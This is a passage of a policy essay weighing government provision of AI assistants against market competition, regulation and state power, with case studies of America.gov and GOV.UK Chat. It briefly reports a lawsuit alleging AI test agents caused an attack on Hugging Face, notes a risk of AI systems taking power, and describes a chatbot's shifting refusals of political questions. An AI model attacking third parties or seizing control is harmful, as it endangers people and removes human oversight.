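- Democratising development means helping more people design, build and adapt AI, for example by sharing models and computing power.
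- Democratising profits means spreading the money that AI earns, for example through taxes.
- Democratising governance means giving more people influence over how AI is used, developed and shared.

A government that gives everyone an assistant democratises the use of AI. Seger and colleagues mention that a tool for drafting formal letters could help people with little education make complaints. But a citizen with a free account has no say in how the developer trains the model, what the model refuses to do or when the service ends. Publishing the model's weights and offering cheap compute would open up development as well. Bernie Sanders's proposed sovereign wealth fund would spread profits and give the government some influence over decisions through board seats.

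Seger and colleagues give priority to governance because they think wide access is good only if it serves the interests and values of the people it affects. They use the example of an AI system that helps discover drugs but could also discover poisons. Few people other than pharmaceutical researchers would benefit from using it themselves. The public might therefore decide democratically to restrict access to a small number of licensed users and share the medicines with everyone.

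Wide access can also come about without a democratic decision. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, objected to "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling powerful AI, and defended his company's release of its image model as a way to spread control. Seger and colleagues observe that this left open who should make such an important decision. They suggest several methods, including citizens' assemblies, in which a representative group of people chosen by lot hears from experts before making recommendations. An open consultation is a weaker basis for a decision because its participants choose themselves.

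The Effective Altruism Forum essay *On democratizing ASI to preserve civil liberties* argues that a majority that decides what a single powerful AI does can force its wishes on everyone else, so many people should have their own AI. Seger and colleagues, by contrast, hold that public decisions about what an assistant may do are what make it democratic. This disagreement matters for the design of a public service because, if the essay is right, those decisions could leave a dissenter with an assistant that won't help her when she most needs it.

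### Full models and restricted services

Howard's main argument is about the form that access takes. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose AI model will never help someone do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this for a computer or a pen. If the law demands such a guarantee, companies have to keep the model to themselves and offer the public a restricted service, such as a chatbot.

People inside the company still have the full model. They can retrain it for new tasks, study and change its weights, and use it to build better models, while customers can do only what the service allows. Howard concludes that anyone with the full version of a powerful model has "far more power" than someone who can use it only through a restricted service, and he fears a society of "haves" and "have-nots".

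Restrictions on an AI service may hardly matter to someone who wants help with a letter. They matter more to a researcher who wants to check a model for hidden loyalties, or to a small company that wants to build a competing product. The restrictions therefore limit some of the people best placed to challenge the model's owner.

The risk of extreme concentration of power is a good reason for governments to support public models. A public body with its own model could give universities, auditors and small firms the deeper access that private companies refuse them. If it also published the weights and offered affordable computing, citizens could adapt the model or pay someone else to do it. They would still lack full access to private frontier models, so the benefit depends on how good the public model is.

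Howard hoped that volunteers could provide open models without the state. He noted in 2023 that the world had more computing capacity in use for games than for AI, and suggested that people could link their home computers to train models. Rising training costs have made this harder. Howard put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $100 million, while 80,000 Hours cites an estimate of $480 million for Grok 4, a later model from xAI. If volunteers can't keep up with such spending, open models will depend more on public money.

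But Howard's argument also counts against the simplest form of public provision. If a government buys everyone a chatbot subscription, citizens get a restricted service for free, but they are still "have-nots" because the company keeps the full model. A state-built assistant that people can use only through an app has the same problem, except that officials hold the full model. Howard expects people who want power to seek positions in the companies that have large models and in the government departments that decide who gets access.

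Full access would include people who want to do harm. Howard accepts this risk. He thinks most people would use open models to create and protect, and that determined criminals would obtain closed ones anyway by theft, bribery or blackmail. Some evidence suggests that restrictions can fail quickly. Seger and colleagues recount that Meta limited the weights of its first LLaMA model to academics and others whom it approved case by case, and that the weights leaked a week later. But Meta had already sent copies to people outside the company, and a model that never leaves its owner's servers should be harder to steal.

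## Objections from competition scholars and economists

Both arguments for public provision start from the worry that a few companies will keep the best AI to themselves. Some economists answer that the market is already making it widely available. Others share the worry but think a public service would hurt small companies more than large ones, pay the companies it is meant to restrain, or leave the causes of their power in place.

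### The market already spreads access

In June 2020 OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3. By early 2026 Google charged $0.10 for the same amount with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is at least as good. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of token prices, reports this 600-fold fall and finds that it sped up in May 2024, when competition replaced better technology as the main cause. The study attributes the change to a price war involving the Chinese developer DeepSeek and to OpenAI's launch of a cheap model, GPT-4o-mini.

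The price of a given level of ability has often fallen even faster, because cheaper models soon match what once required an expensive one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found that the cost of reaching set scores on six tests fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year from April 2023 to March 2025, depending on the score (*Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*). The cost of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The steepest falls came late in the period, so they may not continue. The leading companies also offer free versions of their assistants, and many people pay nothing.

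The leading AI model is now overtaken sooner than it used to be. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

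Open-weight models are not far behind. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The average gap in score, 8 points, was about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Narrower tests show a longer delay, as the results collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* show:

| What Epoch AI compared | Published | Lag of open-weight models |
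|---|---|---|
| Overall capability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Overall capability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber capability | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Even supporters of public AI concede much of this. An essay on Bruce Schneier's website, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, calls the best models "basically commodities" and notes that open and Chinese competitors give away the kind of product OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

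Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the state should stay out of AI. In *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026), he argued against Ezra Klein's proposal for a public model, predicting that a government AI "would be obsolete before it was finished". He argued that governments are good at sending out benefit payments under fixed rules but bad at producing commercial services quickly. The US tax authority recently needed billions of dollars to update its systems, partly to replace a nearly extinct programming language, and the health insurance website Healthcare.gov failed at its launch after years of preparation.

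Nighohossian expected a public AI model to cost far more than a private one. The government would have to compete with the world's richest companies for scarce chips and engineers. Legislators would fight over where to put the data centres, and might insist on union labour or American-made equipment. Each administration could also influence which sources and values the model favoured.

Some of this evidence supports public provision. If only the richest companies in history can afford the chips and engineers, most start-ups can't afford them either, and that is the concentration that supporters complain about. Nighohossian's argument is also mainly against governments building their own models, and it is weaker against governments running open-weight models that others have trained.

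The figures on prices and rankings show that access is spreading, but they are weaker evidence about control. Prices have fallen faster than the two-year halving associated with Moore's law only for cheap and mid-range models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* finds that they halve every 1.10 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that much of the progress on difficult tests had required more expensive models. The rate of decline also varies widely by task. The same paper cites an estimate that the cost of solving one set of maths problems fell 24.5-fold a year, while the cost of solving a harder set fell only 3.23-fold.

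The lead in AI model rankings changes often, but among very few companies. By the scores in Epoch AI's table, every model that took the lead between August 2025 and April 2026 came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Epoch also found that American companies had developed every leading model since 2023, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) advises investors to pay less attention to rankings, which change every few weeks, than to who owns the "complements", meaning the things a model needs to be useful, such as computing power. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) raises the same concern as Narechania and Sitaraman, that competing apps may all depend on the same cloud, chip or model.

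The open-weight lag may be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared results on public and private tests and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference could come from hosting companies that run open models badly. Matching an older closed model is also easier than matching the best one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) recorded that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 already had a score of 60. Such a gap hardly matters to someone drafting a letter, but it matters more to anyone who must defend a computer network against the best system available.

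Cheap access could also end. The essay on Schneier's website expresses doubt that the leading AI companies will ever be sustainably profitable. If they now sell below cost, their customers depend on investors' willingness to cover the losses. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, which would tend to push prices up. Tan and colleagues argue that users of free services often give up their data in exchange and have little power to stop a company from using it.

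Some of the competitors also have state support. Chinese developers benefit from state investment funds, public computing centres and vouchers that lower the cost of computing. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cautions that nobody can tell from the available information how much of their low prices comes from subsidies rather than good engineering or commercial strategy. Some governments also refuse to use these developers' products. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal systems in February 2025, and the Czech Republic adopted a similar restriction that July.

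In 2026, most people with a phone and an internet connection don't need the state to use a helpful assistant. A public service would need another justification for its cost, such as continuing to serve people on known terms when private companies raise their prices or withdraw a model.

### Public provision could hurt small companies first

Public provision can displace private investment or supply that would otherwise have occurred, which economists call crowding out. If a government gives everyone a free assistant, Google can withstand losing some subscribers because it has business customers, other products and large reserves. A start-up that sells a cheap assistant in the local language may lose its whole market. Companies that host open-weight models for a small fee are in a similar position, because Tan and colleagues want public bodies to provide almost the same service. Investors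 will be slow to fund anyone selling a product that they expect the state to give away.

A public service can also displace private companies by competing with them for chips and engineers. If these are as scarce as Nighohossian says, a large public project would make them more expensive, which would hurt start-ups more than Microsoft.

The Brussels think tank Bruegel asks what market failure public money would fix. In a policy brief on European AI, it observes that EU policymakers agree on the need for subsidies but have done less to explain why Europe fell behind, and have debated reforms to encourage private investment even less. If, for example, European start-ups struggle because they can't raise enough capital, a public model would not solve that problem and would give them another competitor.

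EU state aid rules address this kind of harm. According to a report on AI by the Swedish think tank Arena Idé (2026), they cover support that comes from a member state or its resources, favours certain companies or products, distorts competition and affects trade. A government that picked one company without an open tender and paid it generously to provide AI to the whole country would be vulnerable to a challenge. Vouchers that citizens could spend with any supplier would be easier to defend, although most might still go to the best-known brands.

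Private companies also react to public spending, which makes its effects hard to predict. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) studies these reactions with a mathematical model in which an established developer and a new one compete for a business that adapts AI for its own use. Anything the established developer publishes about its technology also makes the newcomer's model cheaper to adapt. Once the customer is valuable enough to compete for, the established developer may therefore keep its fee high and publish less.

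In the same model, the effect of government subsidies on the customer's investment depends on whether developers change their fees and openness in response. If fees stay the same, cheaper computing leaves the customer with more to spend on adapting AI. If developers raise their fees, they collect part of the subsidy.

Supporters of public investment reply that it can attract private money instead of displacing it. The European Commission says its plan for "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for which it announced €20 billion in February 2025, will "crowd in" private investment. According to Internet Policy Review's *The AI Gigafactory*, the EU pays at most 17% of each centre's capital cost, the host country has to match that, and private partners pay the remaining two-thirds and all the running costs. In return, public authorities get a guaranteed share of the computing time.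 Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* puts the EU money committed so far at €1 billion, with a further €4 billion that depends on the next long-term budget.

Start-ups need to rent computing power, so shared computing of this kind could help them, whereas a free assistant would compete with them. But private partners build and run the gigafactories, and *The AI Gigafactory* argues that the contracts move public money and control into private hands. A public project that works through private companies does less to reduce their control, but one that competes with them may displace some of their investment.

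The price of the public service also affects competition. Sanders and Schneier say they do not want to eliminate corporate AI. A public service priced at its running cost would leave room for a small company that could do the job better or more cheaply, but a free one would leave much less. The two aims of public provision therefore conflict, because universal access favours a price of zero, while a healthy market of small suppliers needs a price they can match.

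Nobody knows how large the crowding-out effect would be, because the national services for citizens are too new for their effect on private investment to be clear. The risk is probably greatest for applications and for the hosting of open models, where small companies are common. It is lowest for the most advanced chips, where there are almost no small companies to displace.

### Public money can reach the firms it should restrain

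A public AI programme often has to buy from the companies whose power it is meant to reduce. It may need Nvidia's chips, Amazon's cloud services or licences from OpenAI. The American research pilot, NAIRR, relied largely on computing and model access donated by such companies.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, sees these purchases as part of a wider pattern. It sees the data-centre boom as proof that large technology companies have persuaded governments that AI deserves exceptional support. The companies' case rests on economic growth forecasts that AI Now considers mostly unfounded. Companies often demand tax breaks before they agree to build, and state and local communities stand to lose billions of dollars in revenue. Social Europe's *Europe's AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure* describes a similar problem in the EU as "public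 infrastructure, private rents". The state reduces the risk for investors, while technology companies and data-centre operators may keep most of the gains.

American governments' purchases of AI for their own staff show how a supplier can establish itself. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Wants the U.S. Government to Use ChatGPT* noted that the deal could give OpenAI an edge over its rivals.

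A longer agreement followed in September 2026. OpenAI waives its usual fee of $15 per user per month and charges half price for usage from 1 October 2026 until 31 December 2028. It offers the same terms to state, local and tribal governments, making about 23 million public workers eligible (OpenAI, *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026). More than a million government employees already had access. Each agency pays for its own orders (OpenAI, *A new offer for US government organizations*).

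California accepted these terms for its state and local agencies in December 2026, a few months after agreeing to a half-price deal for Anthropic's Claude. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California*, pointed out that the state's attorney general had sued OpenAI weeks earlier. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's test agents caused an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July, and that the company misled the public about its testing.

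These agreements cover officials, not citizens, but a government that bought an assistant for everyone would face the same problem. The initial price is close to nothing, so an office has little reason not to start using the product. It then becomes part of how the office works, and the bill grows with use. When the discount ends in December 2028, an agency that has built its procedures around ChatGPT may find it as hard to switch providers as Amazon's cloud customers do.

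Officials reply that the government remains free to choose. The General Services Administration says that agencies have no minimum order and pay only for what they use, and it invites other AI companies to make offers. It estimates that its AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion and given roughly 3.5 million federal employees wider access to AI tools. Anthropic offers American governments 40% off Claude. Such competition can get taxpayers a good price, but the money still goes to the leading companies, so it does little to reduce their combined market share.

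California's lawsuit is weak evidence that a state can buy from a company and still hold it to account, because the state sued before it signed the deal. A better test will be how hard California pursues the case once its agencies rely on ChatGPT.

Governments can protect themselves through the contracts they write. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* recommends that public buyers require:

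- documented interfaces, so that other software can connect to the system;
- records that the buyer can export;
- access for auditors;
- plans for keeping the service running;
- a realistic way to leave.

These conditions would not keep public money away from large companies, but they would make it easier to stop paying later.

The argument about public money is strong against subscriptions for everyone but weaker against a publicly run service. Economic Security Project's *Public Options* lists the four models of public AI that Sitaraman and Parek found among nine governments: outsourced provision, networked collaboration, state-corporate fusion and public options. If a government buys licences for a commercial assistant, most of the budget goes to the company that owns it. A public body that runs an open-weight model on its own machines still has to pay for the chips, but not for a cloud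 company's services or the developer's model.

### Regulation reaches the source of market power

Many competition specialists would rather change the rules for the companies that control the cloud and other essential services. The Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest* (2023), from an American organisation that campaigns against monopolies, proposes five immediate steps:

- stop powerful platforms from discriminating between the customers who depend on them;
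- separate cloud computing from the largest technology companies and regulate it as a public utility;
- treat the data that large platforms collect through essential services as public, and set rules for access to it;
- enforce copyright against the same companies;
- reverse the mergers, investments and partnerships through which they try to control AI, and block new ones.

A public model is not among these steps. The institute wants regulators to use existing laws first and create new laws and institutions only where strictly necessary.

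In the earlier example, the tutoring company rents its model from a large firm that sells a rival tutoring app. A non-discrimination rule would require the large firm to offer the small company the same model, on the same terms, as its own product team gets. A separation rule would force the large firm to give up one of the two businesses. Either rule would make the small company safer without requiring the government to train or run a model.

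Other economists and policy analysts also prefer competition policy to public ownership, though they don't all oppose a public service. In *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, the economist Sumit Sharma wants antitrust enforcement to make companies bear the losses from their own risky bets. He rejects government shares in AI companies because they would weaken this discipline and inflate the bubble further. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, argues that a market open to newcomers pushes established firms to keep improving. Jennifer Huddleston and Tad DeHaven go further in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. They prefer voluntary safety frameworks and say the greatest risk is that the government "gets the power to pick" winners at all. They would probably object to a public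 model too, but Sharma's argument is about shares and doesn't settle whether a public model would be acceptable.

Ganesh Sitaraman wants both regulation and public AI. *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, 2024), which he wrote with Alex Pascal, compares AI companies to railways. A railway that owned a coal mine could refuse to carry other companies' coal, or charge them so much that they went out of business, so a competitive coal industry required separating railways from mines. Sitaraman and Pascal suggest similar separations between chip makers, cloud providers and model developers. They also call for more federal investment in public AI, including the staff to run it.

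Glenn Lockwood, an infrastructure engineer, disputes both halves of this programme in his notes on *The National Security Case for Public AI*. He questions whether the railway comparison describes a real threat, and says the government can't simply "invest" its way out of a shortage of skilled people. He also thinks the paper overlooks how well companies, universities and governments already work together on open-source software. His point about staff also matters for regulation, because a regulator needs engineers to judge whether a cloud company treats its customers fairly.

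The main argument for combining regulation with a public option is that regulation makes it easier to leave a supplier and a public option gives customers an alternative. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* adds that a legal right to move data is "largely formal" without compatible formats and affordable transfer. Moving a model can be even harder if it relies on one company's interfaces or chips. The paper also recommends public or shared computing for universities, small firms, regulators and civil-society researchers, as long as the public can see who gets access.

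Neither a separation rule nor a public chatbot would do much about some of the tightest bottlenecks in the supply chain. For example, neither would create a second manufacturer of the most advanced lithography machines, which only ASML makes.

Stronger competition could also make it harder to pay for public services. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) argues that it may shrink AI companies' profits before governments have learned to collect a share of them, so antitrust policy should be judged partly by whether public institutions can still finance broad benefits. A public model that forced prices down would also reduce the profits that Sanders and Schneier want to tax. Customers would gain from the lower prices, but people who use little AI would gain less than they might from a tax-funded service.

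### Public AI may copy the corporate model

Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, questions the goal itself. Her essay on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, criticises efforts to give universities and civil-society groups the means to build their own AI. In her view, these projects often repeat what the industry is doing, for example by training large language models for European languages, and they assume that AI is good and that the public will benefit if more people use it. She thinks that, without proper safeguards, AI often leads to surveillance and manipulation and concentrates power in the hands of its developers and vendors.

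She would put the effort into holding AI's owners to account through measures such as independent audits, public registers of the AI that governments use, disclosure of contracts and lobbying, support for trade unions, and legal action. She also wants tools that help people refuse AI. AI Now similarly calls for public innovation "without AI at the center".

A public model doesn't have to repeat every corporate practice, as the openness of Apertus shows. Public models could also help with the audits that Birhane wants. Tan and colleagues report that outside researchers often can't tell which version of a commercial model they are testing, or whether it matches the one that customers use. They also report that the company can withdraw the researchers' access. A public body could open its records and give auditors a system to compare with commercial ones.

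But this doesn't answer Birhane's point about priorities. Money and political attention spent on a national assistant can't go to auditors or trade unions, and she doubts that more technology will solve problems caused by unequal power. She allows that dismissing all such projects as unhelpful might be a mistake. Her criticism applies most strongly to a government that measures success by the number of users. She also complains that people already have no meaningful way to opt out of AI. A guarantee of access leaves them free to decline it only if schools, employers and public offices still deal with people who don't use it.

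## The objection that the state would hold the power instead

A public AI service also has an owner, so taking AI away from a few companies doesn't necessarily spread power more widely. If most citizens rely on an assistant that the government runs, officials can influence what people read, see what they ask and cut them off. Public AI might therefore replace several companies that watch and influence people with one institution that can also arrest them, since the government commands the police and the army.

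### How a government differs from a company

Suppose a woman asks an assistant how to contest an eviction, how to complain about a police officer and which party plans to raise her benefits. A company that runs the assistant could slant the answers, sell what it learns about her or close her account. A government could also slant the answers or close the account. It has its own interest in many of the questions that matter most to her, because it employs the police officer, pays the benefits and is led by one of the parties.

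Voters can remove a government that misleads them, but only if they find out. A government that runs their main source of answers can make them less likely to find out. A company that slants its answers can at least expect rivals and regulators to look for proof.

Records of people's questions are also more dangerous when the state holds them. Companies mostly want them in order to sell things or improve their products. Officials could search them for evidence of tax evasion, illegal immigration or plans for a protest. People who have done nothing wrong might stop asking about sensitive subjects if they thought officials could read their questions.

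A person banned by one company can use another company's assistant. Losing access to a government assistant would matter more if it was also the normal way to apply for benefits, or if the free public service had driven cheap private ones out of business. A service that requires a digital identity would also exclude people without the right documents, even if nobody had banned them.

Private provision gives citizens only limited protection from the state, because governments can already use legal orders to obtain companies' records. But a company can contest an order in court, whereas an agency that holds the records may not need an order at all. Democratic governments are, however, constrained by elections, constitutional limits and freedom-of-information laws, most of which don't apply to companies. The objection is therefore strongest where courts and the press are weak. Even where they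 are strong, a later government inherits the system and may have less respect for the rules.

### The debate about a single state-led project

People are having a similar argument about who should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Some want Western countries to merge their efforts into one project, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* examines what would happen if only one project did pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. Several companies working under strict government safety rules would not count as centralised in this sense.

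The researchers conclude that it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would be "probably net bad", because it would increase the risk that a small group gains too much power. They would rather improve the governance of whatever arrangement emerges than campaign for a single project.

Readers who replied to the paper raised several objections:

- **Security.** A single project might be easier to protect against spies. The researchers agree that it would probably be more secure, but expect the US government to be able to give strong protection to between two and five projects.
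- **Loss of control.** The paper's conclusion depends on a low probability that AI systems themselves take power. If that danger is large, it matters less which people own the AI.
- **Unequal access.** One reader argued that people outside the project could wait a few years for its benefits, and that totalitarianism was a far greater worry. The researchers answered that a large imbalance of power, even a short one, makes totalitarianism more likely.
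- **Management.** A single project would probably have worse managers than the best of several competitors, so centralising might slow progress down.

The objection about loss of control seems the most serious. If companies racing each other are likely to release a system nobody can control, a single careful project could be safer even if it gave its leaders a great deal of power. *ai centralization and the one ring*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that deliberately presents only the case against centralisation, accepts that separate projects may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

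Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a case in which AI improves so quickly that the first project to build AGI determines what happens next. The project's leaders might share their power by publishing their models or handing them to elected leaders, but nobody could make them do so. Plans for universal access have the same weakness if they rely on the leading developer to hand out each improved system.

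A service for citizens differs from a single project, which would stop everyone else from training the most advanced models. A government can offer everyone an assistant while companies continue to build and sell their own. It doesn't need to train a model, because it can run an existing one. Most of the concerns about a single project therefore don't apply to the service.

A state could, however, use the infrastructure for public provision to increase its own power. A government that serves millions of people needs large data centres, engineers and contracts with chip suppliers. In an emergency, it could use the same data centres to train its own model, or to run many copies of an existing one for the police and the army. A promise of free access could also make centralisation more popular, because citizens might accept a state monopoly over the best systems if they got a weaker version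 free. A law could limit these dangers by reserving the public data centres for public use and guaranteeing that private developers can still compete.

### What happened at America.gov

Two governments opened official chatbots to the public in 2026. Both answer questions using official information and neither is a general-purpose AI, so they offer little evidence about what would happen if a state gave everyone a full assistant. But they do show that the operator has a lot of control and that users can see little of it.

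The Trump administration launched America.gov, an AI chatbot, on 29 September. It uses information from about 29,000 government websites to answer questions about matters such as passports, Social Security cards and campsites in national parks. Users can also speak to it or upload PDF files (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*). At launch it could only give information, but from 2027 the government wants people to use it to complete forms and renewals, including enrolment in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people.

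An executive order makes America.gov the single online entry point for federal services that have more than 100,000 users a year. The order excludes tax filing, the military and the intelligence agencies, according to The National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*. Telephone, postal and in-person services must continue, which protects people who can't or won't use the site's chatbot. However, the White House budget office can add or remove services by memorandum, without a new order.

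The stated privacy rules are fairly strict. Users don't need an account. Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* reports that, under the site's policy, it does not keep people's messages or use their precise location. A notice quoted in FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together* adds three details:

- The site may use a person's approximate location.
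- The companies that supply the AI do not keep questions or answers.
- The site may store an answer for up to two hours, under a code computed from the question instead of the question itself.

These rules will be harder to keep when people use the site to apply for benefits, because applications contain personal details that somebody has to store. The executive order leaves each agency in charge of its own records and disclaims any central system of records about individuals. The National Law Review still expects questions under the Privacy Act of 1974, because one chatbot will connect people to many agencies. The order also requires the site to work with Login.gov, the government's identity service, so officials may later be able to link a person's questions to their name.

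The service depends on large companies as well as on the state. Joe Gebbia, the government's chief design officer, said that it runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. Google confirmed its involvement, but Grok's maker had not announced its own at the time of the launch. FedScoop reported that it was unclear how the government had procured either model. At the ceremony, Trump thanked Musk, a former leader of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting group, for first imagining how technology could transform government.

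In February 2026, more than 30 civic groups told the budget office that Grok's record on accuracy and neutrality broke the administration's own rules for buying AI, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. A public service of this kind gives some power to both companies and the state, rather than moving it from one to the other.

Within hours, users had reason to wonder who controlled the site's answers. It at first stated that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election, which Trump denies. According to *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, the answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When reporters asked again about the election, and when they asked whether Congress had impeached Trump, the site replied that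 it couldn't answer "political questions".

The next morning, the chatbot's answers were less consistent. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) reports that one Axios journalist got a refusal while a colleague in Arkansas was told that Biden had won. By the time the article appeared, Lotz was getting the original answers again. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* found that the site still contradicted Trump's claim about record inflation under Biden, but a CNN reporter who asked about the same claim that day got a refusal.

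Some refusals concerned the programmes that the site is supposed to explain. For example, The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies* reports that the site was asked how many people would lose Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other services under Trump's budget law. On the first day, the site cited an official estimate that 10.4 million people would lose health insurance by 2034, but a day later it gave no estimate.

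The New Republic, which is strongly critical of Trump, concluded that someone had probably altered the chatbot to protect him. The evidence doesn't establish this. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Axios that the questions might be near the limit of what the models treat as too political, so chance decides the result. Gemini and Grok might also respond differently, or the site might be reusing stored answers. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an organisation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance was possible but said officials might also be shaping the answers to suit the president.

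Nobody outside the government could tell which explanation was right, because the government had not published the models' instructions. The same secrecy would make it hard to prove deliberate interference in a general-purpose assistant, which people would ask about far more than federal services.

Britain's GOV.UK Chat, which opened in May 2026, has a similar purpose but treats identity differently. It uses official guidance to answer questions on subjects such as tax, childcare and pensions. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, people must download the government's app, sign in with a GOV.UK One Login account and choose to turn the chatbot on. Helplines remain open. Participation is therefore an explicit choice, but users must identify themselves before they can ask anything, whereas Americans can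 ask America.gov questions anonymously, at least until the transactions begin.

### Whether better institutions would help

An independent agency could run the assistant the way a public broadcaster runs a news service. The BBC has a royal charter and gets most of its money from a licence fee, and its editors, not ministers, decide what to broadcast. A similar AI agency would need several years of guaranteed funding, a board that ministers couldn't dismiss at will, and sole authority over the assistant's instructions. An official who disliked an answer about an election would then have no right to change it.

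An assistant is harder to monitor than a broadcaster. Viewers of the evening news all see the same programme, so critics can point to bias, but an assistant answers each person in private, and journalists at Axios got different answers on the same morning. The agency would have to publish the assistant's instructions, announce each change and let outsiders test the system continually. Even an independent agency would hold a store of questions that the police could demand. Politicians can also still punish an agency through its budget, as the US Congress did when it withdrew federal money from public broadcasting in 2025.

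**Several competing suppliers**, such as the three business groups that South Korea chose for its programme, would make it harder to mislead everyone at once. Users could ask a second assistant if they doubted the first, or switch if they lost access to it. This works only if users can choose. America.gov runs on two companies' models, but its users can't pick between them.

Competition among suppliers does little to prevent state surveillance, because the government could write the same conditions into every contract, including a duty to hand over records. The suppliers may also want the records for themselves. TechRadar's *'Other governments will be watching this closely'* reports that the South Korean science ministry expects participating companies to develop sources of revenue, and that the ministry gave the use of people's prompts as an example. Citizens could then be exposed to both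 state and corporate power.

**Provision by states or cities** would prevent a national government from controlling every public assistant. If a state's leaders opposed the president, its assistant could continue to answer questions that the federal one avoids, and comparing the two would help expose interference. But a mayor or governor can also misuse records, and city officials may know the people asking the questions. Smaller governments also have less money to build their own assistants, so they are likely to buy from the leading companies, as California did. That brings back the original problem of corporate power.

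Governments could instead divide the service by subject. John Park, an engineer at an AI start-up, told TechRadar that the United States would most likely develop separate programmes for tax, benefits, healthcare, education and libraries. No single office would then see a person's questions about both health and taxes. Park was making a prediction, though, and a single entry point such as America.gov moves towards combining these services.

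Open weights give people an alternative to the state's own service. If the state publishes its model, a university or a company can run a copy, and officials can't cut off that copy's users or read what they ask. Researchers can also test the published copy at length. However, the government could run a different version from the one it published, or keep the same model and change the instructions or filters around it. If officials did interfere with America.gov, changing the instructions or filters would have been the easiest method, and published weights would not have revealed it.

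Most people would still use the official service, but even a few independent copies would provide something to compare it with. Copies already downloaded are also the only safeguard here that a government can't withdraw by changing a law or a budget.

**Legal limits on logs** deal most directly with surveillance. If the service deletes each conversation at once, no later government can search it. The limits need to be in a statute, because an agency can rewrite a privacy notice at any time. They also need to cover the companies that supply the models and forbid officials from reading conversations as they happen. Rules on logs do not prevent slanted answers or exclusion.

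Deleting data becomes difficult when the assistant acts on people's behalf. Nik Kairinos, who runs a company that tests AI services, told TechRadar that the standard for knowing what a system did, and why, is "far higher" once it carries out transactions. Kairinos has a commercial interest in more testing, but the point is sound. If an assistant cancels someone's benefit by mistake, that person needs a record to prove it. The service could delete ordinary conversations and keep a short record of each transaction, with a copy for the citizen. Park would also bar using such information for advertising, commercial profiling or training models.

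A government could combine these measures, since an independent agency protects the AI's answers, a choice of suppliers limits exclusion, and deleting user data limits surveillance. Together they would make abuse slower and easier to notice, but they would not stop a government that was prepared to ignore the courts and seize the servers.

### Who is liable for mistakes

Kairinos asks who should answer for the harm if a publicly provided assistant gives someone wrong information: the government that commissioned it, the company that built it, or both. He adds that citizens will not have chosen their provider and that many won't know which one they are using.

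At least one private company has already lost this argument. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

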